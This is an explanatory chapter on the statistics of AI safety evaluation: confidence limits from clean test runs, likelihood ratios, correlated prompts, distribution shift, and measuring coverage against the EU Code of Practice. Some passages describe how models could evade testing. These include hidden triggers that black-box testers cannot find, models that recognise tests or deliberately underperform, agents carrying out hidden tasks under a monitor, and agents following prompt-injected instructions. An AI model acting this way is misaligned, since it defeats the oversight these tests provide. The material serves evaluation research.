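Suppose an evaluator has dealt with every problem in the previous section except rarity. The tests resemble real use, the model doesn't recognise them as tests, and the graders notice every failure. The evaluator runs the coding assistant 500 times, and it never deletes a file that the user wanted to keep. This is a clean result, meaning that the evaluator saw no instance of the unwanted behaviour. Either the assistant never deletes such files, or it occasionally does but happened not to in these 500 runs.

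### The chance of seeing nothing

If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, each run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, we multiply these probabilities:

P(clean result) = (1 − p)ⁿ

An assistant that deletes files in 0.1% of runs would get through 500 runs without a deletion 61% of the time.

After n clean trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The limit is the value of p at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 500 runs the limit is 0.6%.

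*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. The approximation 3/n is poor only for very small samples. With ten trials, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For 99% confidence, the approximation becomes 4.6/n.

The 0.6% limit means that a model with a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. To go further and say that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6%, the evaluator would also need to judge how likely different rates were before the test.

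Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, although it can give a side effect a higher frequency rating than it deserves. The limit is the highest rate the trial could not rule out, not a best estimate of the true rate. A model that never misbehaves still gets a limit of 3% after 100 tests.

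*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. Kaur calls it false certification when a model with a real harm rate produces a clean result. The table gives the probability of false certification for several harm rates and test sizes.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
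|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench 59% of the time.

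### Eight test suites

Kaur compared eight widely used suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. The largest has 2,100, so none reaches the 2,995 needed when the rate is 0.1%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the largest suite would need about 140 times as many prompts.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose a new model halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, the chance would be 22.6%, and across the eight suites it ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% without having good evidence that the model is safer than its predecessor.

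Calling this exercise an "audit" overstates it, because the calculations use only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest consists here of 250 safe prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, so we could learn nothing about harmful answers from a perfect score. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all this but defends the comparison because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

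For any suite, the required number of prompts is about 3/p, whatever rate p is assumed. Which row of the table applies to a particular harm depends on that harm's actual rate, which is often unknown. Kaur notes that the base rates for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are contested and largely unmeasured. The paper shows what a suite could establish if the rate were 0.01%, but it doesn't show that any real harm has a rate that low.

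### How much a clean result should change belief

A confidence limit describes one model. To decide whether to release it, a developer wants to know how far the result should shift the balance between two possibilities, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that a single trial reveals harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the same probability if it is acceptable. An acceptable model may still fail occasionally, and graders may raise false alarms, so q₀ can be above zero. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − q₁)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − q₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

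likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%, and considers only the lower rate safe. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.073 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it reduces the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

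For common harms, then, a clean result from a test of modest size is strong evidence. For example, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that a model produces a harm at a rate of 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 divide those odds by ten. Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, which is fair provided the prompts are independent and resemble the use that matters.

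Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, an unsafe model with a harmful-answer rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers, and an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. A single harmful answer therefore also favours the acceptable model. It divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about seven, while a clean result divides them by about 14. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence.

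One failure in 520 trials counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Below 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence, and for very rare harms it doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result hardly changes them. A failure that researchers can reproduce also settles whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, which no number of clean trials can do.

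How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should approve release only if the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 to 100 or lower, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. With the acceptable rate again set at half the unsafe rate, this takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, 92,097 if it is 0.01%, and more than 900,000 if it is 0.001%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, and argues that for harms that would require more, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

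### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent trials. In practice, people who write tests often produce many versions of one request, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry the same amount of information. A standard approximation from survey research is:

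effective sample size = n / [1 + (c − 1) × ρ]

Here c is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 274. In families of 25 with the same correlation, it is about 153, and the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. If all ten versions of a request always get the same result, 520 prompts amount to 52 trials, and the limit is nearly 6%. Kaur warns that this is a rough guide and recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly.

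Google DeepMind, for example, argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence here included the model's poor results on 11 tests of situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to understand and exploit its own circumstances. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that nine of the 11 tests were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The others involved repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs.

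The suite therefore contained about three distinct tests. A model that fails to edit one configuration file may well fail to edit the other eight for the same reason. That reason might be a lack of persistence or of skill with tools, in which case the nine failures would be weak evidence about awareness.

Evaluators can also miscount by choosing the wrong unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't report how many of those responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

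The miscounting can be worse when a person attacks the model. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start over without the first expert's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary use

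Even with thousands of independent prompts, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the test distribution. To apply that bound to deployment, an evaluator has to assume that the test and deployment distributions are alike in the ways that affect harm.

Kaur tested part of this assumption by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure compared words, and the other used a neural network to compare meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the measure, but only about 0.056 to the real queries. The two benchmarks drew on a narrow and partly overlapping range of requests, so using both adds less variety than their combined size suggests.

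This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary chat, as expected of collections of harmful requests. They could still resemble the requests of people who really want to do harm, as their designers intend. To check, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

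Similar texts do not always produce similar behaviour. In the poisoned-recipe experiment, two questions that differed only in the kind of trip produced very different rates of misconduct.

### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large an error can result when test and deployment inputs have different distributions. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain inputs, called triggers. A random input is a trigger with probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in deployment. Evaluators cannot tell the two models apart unless a test includes a trigger.

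An unsafe model can pass its tests without being deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it mostly on clear roads and rarely in snow. A buyer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the unsafe model's average harm on triggers and on other inputs. In deployment, the average harm of the two models therefore differs by at least δ × L. An evaluator runs m random tests and uses the results to estimate a model's average harm in deployment. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

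(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that none of the m tests includes a trigger. If none does, the evaluator sees the same behaviour from both models and can't tell them apart. An evaluator who considers them equally likely will then give an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values half the time. Such an estimate is off by at least δL/2, so the expected error in this case is at least δL/4.

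Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs and one in ten deployment inputs, the evaluator runs 10,000 tests, and the unsafe model does the maximum harm on triggers and none elsewhere. Then ε = 0.00001, m = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. The first factor is 0.025 and the second is about 0.905, so the unavoidable expected error is about 0.023, almost a quarter of the unsafe model's true average harm of 0.1. This figure is conservative, because an evaluator who saw no triggers and reported 0.05, halfway between the two models' average harms, would be off by 0.05 for either model.

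The evaluator would need 100,000 tests on average to encounter the first trigger, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance of encountering one. These numbers match the bottom row of Kaur's table because both results are calculated from the chance of seeing nothing in repeated trials. If harm is equally rare in testing and in use, a developer who misses it has missed something rare. Missing it has much more serious consequences in Srivastava's example, where the harm is 10,000 times as common in use as in testing.

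### Whether a skilled search can do better

Evaluators don't have to test at random. An expert can follow up suspicious answers and try variations, so Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. The worst-case expected error is then at least:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the same values for ε, L and m, this is about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. The difference comes from the example Srivastava uses in the proof, where a random rule scatters the triggers over all possible inputs. No question is more likely than any other to hit a trigger, so skilled questioning can't find the triggers any faster. But the scattering also makes them, on average, just as rare in deployment as in testing, so the result doesn't show that missing them would do much damage.

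Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can be present in every deployment input and still be practically impossible for an outside tester to find.

These are worst-case constructions, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. Triggers that arise in training usually have some pattern, like the mention of fishing in the recipe experiment, and a skilled evaluator can follow up the first sign of one. The proofs also assume that the unsafe model gives no sign of its fault on any other input. If it behaves slightly oddly elsewhere, a good investigator can follow that up too. The theorems therefore show that black-box testing can't be guaranteed to work, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

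In Kaur's version of the likelihood ratio, a failed attack by skilled attackers can be stronger evidence of safety, because the ratio depends on detection rates as well as the number of trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that when the unsafe rate is 0.1%.

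A failed campaign is much weaker evidence if the attack also succeeds against most acceptable models. With success rates of 90% against models that have the behaviour and 85% against acceptable ones, even five independent failed campaigns divide the odds by less than eight. If both rates are 90%, the failures provide no evidence. Developers often report only how frequently an attack works, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Kaur's percentages are invented for illustration. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour.

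Kaur says that a search method would weaken the paper's conclusions if the work it required rose more slowly than 1/p as harm became rarer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) come close to such a method for the narrower problem of estimating the probability that a model will answer a *given* prompt harmfully. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply.

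Their method, importance sampling, uses a copy of the model whose activations they have changed to make harmful answers more likely. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten. Each time the copy gives that answer, the researchers count it as 0.001 of a harmful answer, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 500 attempts, the copy would give the answer about 50 times, for a weighted total of about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000.

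With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Across their benchmarks, their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which is too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

The ordinary samples also showed that testing one answer per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

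Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also use the model's internals to direct a search. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so the combined probability of any harmful answers the search finds is a guaranteed minimum for the true rate. One experiment on a small Llama model judged answers harmful solely by whether they contained a word from a forbidden list. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and left an upper limit of about 5% on their probability. With the same amount of generated text, the directed search proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. The method can prove that harm is possible, but not that a model is safe.

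Both methods need access to the model's weights or activations, which many outside evaluators don't have. They also need someone to supply the prompt, and the choice of prompt can greatly change the result. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from under one in a million to 19%. Directed search therefore makes a rare failure much easier to measure once the evaluator knows where to look, but it helps less in finding a situation that nobody has thought of.

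### Too few trials, the wrong distribution, or a blind test

A clean result can mislead for three reasons, and running more trials corrects only one of them. In each example below, a faulty model is likely to pass 520 tests.

| Problem | Behaviour of the model | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 52,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Misbehaves in 0.01% of tests and 0.01% of real sessions | 95% | 0.6% |
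| Wrong distribution | Never misbehaves in tests, but does so in 10% of real sessions | 100% | 100% |
| Test cannot detect the behaviour | Misbehaves in 5% of tests and real sessions, but graders never recognise it | 100% | 100% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly distinguish sampling error from validity. They treat the share of attacks that succeed as an estimate of a probability. That probability has a definite meaning only if the evaluator specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent and under what conditions the attacker works. A judge, who may be a person or a program, then serves as a proxy for the definition of success. More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't fix validity problems such as a poor judge or a badly chosen set of prompts.

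A test that detects a behaviour only some of the time can still limit how common that behaviour is. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it reveals a behaviour when the model has it. If graders recognise only 20% of harmful answers, the sensitivity for each harmful answer is 20%. In that case, 520 clean trials limit the rate of *recognised* harm to about 0.6%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.9%. In general, the rule of three becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity). As sensitivity approaches zero, the limit rises until it excludes nothing. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the evaluator can't calculate a limit on the true rate.

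When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The length of observation matters for AI agents too, because five hundred ten-minute sessions are poor evidence about a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for a week.

A model that recognises tests can be hard to assign to one row. Kaur points out that if it adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation, later results follow from that choice, so thousands of clean trials may provide little more information than a few. A positive control that doesn't hide its behaviour would also make the test look more sensitive than it is. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar concern about capability tests, where a model might deliberately underperform. Its scores would then show the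 least it can do, and the DeepMind safety case offered no argument to rule out such underperformance.

Barrett and colleagues asked whether each piece of evidence in that safety case was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They chose not to publish numerical ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Kaur's formula is exact, but it has a similar practical weakness because evaluators rarely know q₁ and q₀.

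Developers could report much more than they do. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one measurement of harm that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

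## Measuring coverage against a list of risks and capabilities

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case read its tests and sorted them into groups. Evaluators can estimate the coverage of any set of tests in much the same way. They list what needs testing, assign each test item to one or more entries on the list, and count the entries that have at least one item. If k of n entries do, then:

coverage = k / n

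Measuring coverage against a list requires no access to a model and immediately shows which entries nobody has tested. But the result depends on several choices evaluators make before counting.

### The choices behind the count

A developer that writes its own list knows the model well but may include mainly the failures it already tests for, which makes its coverage look high. A regulator has less reason to flatter the developer, but laws describe risks in broad terms that are hard to test directly. Whoever writes the list also has to decide how finely to divide it, such as whether "cyberattacks" should be one entry or 20.

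Someone then has to assign each test item to the risks or capabilities on the list. A question about how computer viruses spread might count towards offensive cyber capability, general knowledge, or both, and two careful people may disagree about which.

The last choice is what to count. A count of items rewards whoever writes the most questions, so 1,000 versions of one request would look like thorough testing. A count of distinct situations avoids this, but it still treats a poor test as equal to a good one. What a developer really wants to know is how sensitive the tests are to each failure. A more general formula allows for this:

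coverage = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here the weight wᵢ is the importance of entry i, the weights sum to 1, and dᵢ is the sensitivity of the tests for entry i. The simple count k/n is the special case in which every entry matters equally and a single test item is certain to reveal the failure.

Choosing the weights is difficult too. Yu and colleagues use estimates that 5.93% of real chatbot queries involve sexual content and 0.05% involve self-harm. If we weighted entries by frequency, sexual content would count about 120 times as much as self-harm, although a bad answer about self-harm could lead to someone's death. Weighting by severity would correct this, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguish between levels of severity.

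### What the EU Code of Practice asks evaluators to cover

The best-known official list comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's own wording, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

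Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four a mandatory floor. Signatories must also compile their own list of further risks, drawing on incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring models after release. To help them, the Code lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate. The Code calls these lists non-exhaustive.

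Signatories then develop scenarios for each risk and evaluate the model. They must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as likely misusers would, and must give the model the tools it will have in use. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, and the Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days. To show that results carry over to real use, a signatory might document how its test environment differs from the real world.

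The Code sets no coverage percentage and no minimum number of test items. A company that ran one weak test for each entry would have 100% coverage by the simple count but still fall well short of these requirements.

### Bench-2-CoP

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Code's list is covered by well-known benchmarks. They used 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The final Code contains slightly more; for example, it separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values.

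The team read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks they report. It chose five of these:

- MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out falsehoods
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
- Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks

It added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU.

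A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned each question to the entries it tests. To check the model, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, 61.6% of questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in total concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned CBRN capabilities and five concerned autonomy. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion or conflict with other AI systems.

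The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several entries. Prandi and colleagues describe the two large percentages as shares of the *relevant* questions, but their published counts reproduce both figures when the denominator is every question in each benchmark. Averaging across benchmarks gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions the same weight as MMLU's 115,700. Reliability ranks second in the averages, but in the raw totals it ranks third with 36,258 questions, behind bias with 56,249.

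The same data support very different statements about coverage.

| List and standard | Entries that meet it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Four risks, at least one question each | 4 | 100% |
| 22 capabilities and propensities, at least one question each | 17 | 77% |
| The same 22, at least 1,000 questions each | 6 | 27% |

The measured coverage of each risk depends just as much on which capabilities and propensities count towards it. The Code doesn't specify this for the four risks, so the team had to decide. Under its mapping, 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation and 0.4% on loss of control. The first figure is so high because the team counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

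### What the zeros do and don't establish

Five of the six benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, and BBQ tests bias. Exam questions are unlikely to reveal whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so zeros for such entries are unsurprising. The selection also omits relevant tests, such as SecureBio, a biological-risk test that Prandi and colleagues' own survey lists among the benchmarks OpenAI and Anthropic use. The 17 CBRN questions are therefore a poor guide to how carefully the two companies test for these risks.

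Developers' private tests are also missing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists cyber and CBRN evaluations that developers report running themselves. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests, but reply that the public can't hold anyone to account using tests it can't see. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't support their suggestion that developers are unaware of these capabilities.

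We can learn little about the rare entries from the check against human labels. There were only 17 CBRN questions, and a sample of 597 questions would contain an average of about 0.05 of them, so it almost certainly contained none. We therefore can't use the check to estimate how many CBRN questions Gemini missed. Some of Gemini's more common labels also look doubtful. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for exam questions written by experts. Only 30 questions in the human sample came from that benchmark, too few for such errors to have much effect on the overall agreement.

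Most importantly, a question can belong to an entry without being able to reveal the failure. Most of the 9,502 questions counted under processing images, sound and other media only describe something visual in words. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent ask about ethical theories. A badly misaligned model could answer all of these correctly, so d is close to zero for this entry despite hundreds of questions. A single well-designed experiment could have a high d but would add little to a count of questions.

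*Bench-2-CoP* does establish its more modest conclusion, that these public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance on their own.

### Newer tests fill some empty entries

Later audits found public tests for several of the entries that previously had none. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including a set for loss of control, and ran them on 18 models. They linked benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the four risks, and they accept that reasonable experts might draw these links differently.

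Coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 model responses that two AI judges both graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. These figures exclude items that a fixed rule could grade, so they are only a rough guide to the balance of the whole collection.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found six benchmarks devoted to autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while a monitor watches. Another benchmark used more than 100,000 trials to test whether models resist being shut down. There are also benchmarks for collusion between AI systems, and METR measures capabilities relevant to AI research. RepliBench appeared in the same year as *Bench-2-CoP*, so at least one of that paper's zeros came from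 its choice of benchmarks rather than a lack of public tests.

### Many topics, few kinds of situation

Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test how safely AI agents behave. They found 40, which together give primary attention to nine of ten categories of risk, or 90% coverage by a simple count. The exception is robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords the same request.

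The methods vary much less than the topics. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in sandboxes, often with simplified or invented tools. Four run real tools inside isolated containers, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-eight use fixed rules for scoring, for example by checking whether the agent called a forbidden tool, and 26 give the agent only a limited set of tools.

There are good reasons for these choices. Anthropic's false police tip shows what can happen when an evaluation isn't isolated from the real world, and a fixed rule produces the same result every time. But a rule that checks whether an agent sent a password to an attacker's address won't detect an agent that posts the password on a public page.

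Benchmarks can therefore together cover many topics but few kinds of situation. A topic counts as covered once it has one benchmark, and benchmark makers usually build whichever situation is safest and easiest to score.

The nine benchmarks on groups of interacting agents all use sandboxes and limited tools. The six on agents' memory all test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information. None of the six tests for the ordinary failure in which an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and drops the instruction to ask before acting. Nearly all the tests of an agent's effects on its environment involve household robots.

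These classifications are partly a matter of judgement. The lead author first assigned the risk categories, and AI models then checked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the assignments, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates their reliability, because the models saw the existing answers.

Two benchmarks on the same topic can also give opposite results. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on two benchmarks for it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of 50 InjecAgent tests. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including hidden ones. But such agents should then fail InjecAgent too, so a scoring error or a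 difference in the attacks seems at least as likely. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks to cover prompt injection could have reached the opposite conclusion with the other.

Emmerson and colleagues varied the situation more systematically by placing the request from each test item inside a realistic job, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish. On a scale where higher is safer, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 on the original items to 52 in these scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91. The original items alone would have overstated DeepSeek's safety in the realistic scenarios and slightly understated Claude's.

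However, changing the situation can change what an item tests. A human rater compared 96 of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the figure was only 67%. Evaluators who rewrite items to create new situations therefore need to check that each new version still belongs to the same entry on the list.

Ordinary safety benchmarks are narrow in a similar way. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 test single exchanges in isolation and 186 use a fixed dataset.

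### One test set, four percentages

Suppose a developer lists five ways its coding assistant could do harm. Its tests address four of them, so they cover 80% of the list. A colleague then divides each harm into four situations where it might occur, giving 20 entries.

| Harm | The user asks for it | Hidden text asks for it | A deadline is close | Late in a long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Tested | – | Tested | – |
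| Leaking passwords | Tested | Tested | – | – |
| Tampering with tests | Tested | – | – | – |
| Installing unsafe software | – | Tested | – | – |
| Resisting a stop command | – | – | – | – |

The tests cover six of these 20 entries, or 30%, though neither the tests nor the model has changed. Dividing the list further, by programming language or available tools, would usually lower the figure again. If every possible conversation had its own entry, coverage would be close to zero for any test set.

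Weights can move the figure in the other direction. Suppose that direct requests make up 70% of the occasions when these harms could arise, the other three situations make up 10% each, and the five harms are equally common. The tests cover three of the five harms for direct requests, two for hidden text and one for deadlines. Weighted coverage is 0.7 × 3/5 + 0.1 × 2/5 + 0.1 × 1/5 = 48%.

Accounting for the tests' sensitivity lowers coverage. If the tests for each of the six entries would reveal the failure only half the time, and we weight all 20 entries equally, coverage is 6 × 0.5 / 20 = 15%. The developer could honestly report 80%, 30%, 48% or 15%, provided it explained which list and counting method it used.

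Percentages based on the same list and rules are still comparable. If a second test set covers 12 of the 20 entries, it reaches more of the situations the colleague thought worth separating. The blank cells are often more useful than the total because they show the developer what to build next. Here, nobody has tested the assistant late in a long session, a gap the five-entry list would not have shown.

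Coverage also doesn't measure how likely a model is to be safe. A model may fail the tests in every covered entry, or behave perfectly in the untested ones. The prompts in a covered entry may also all differ from those of real users, like the benchmark prompts that Kaur compared with ordinary chats. Readers can easily miss such limits. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people about their published risk scores, 20 felt they understood what a score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

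A behaviour missing from the list has zero weight in the formula, so it doesn't affect the percentage. False police tips would probably have been missing before July 2026. If the developer in the example adds them as a 21st entry, coverage falls from 30% to 29%, even though the tests haven't changed. The developer could also raise its coverage of the original five harms from 80% to 100% without running any new tests, by deleting "resisting a stop command" from the list.

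The Code's requirements for open-ended testing and learning from incidents help companies find missing entries. Estimating how much remains undiscovered requires a different method, which starts from the failures testers have already found.

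## Estimating failures that have not been seen

Testers who have found 40 kinds of failure in an AI model can get a rough idea of how many kinds they missed, though not which ones, from how often each known kind appeared. If every kind appeared dozens of times, more testing will probably find the same kinds again. If many kinds appeared only once, the testers nearly missed them and have probably missed others that are just as rare.

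Other fields have used rare observations to study unseen cases for decades. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Fisher, Corbet and Williams showed in 1943 that counts of rarely seen species contain information about the part of an animal population nobody has observed. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample and words as species. They concluded that the counts were consistent with Shakespeare knowing at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his surviving works.

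### The Good–Turing estimate

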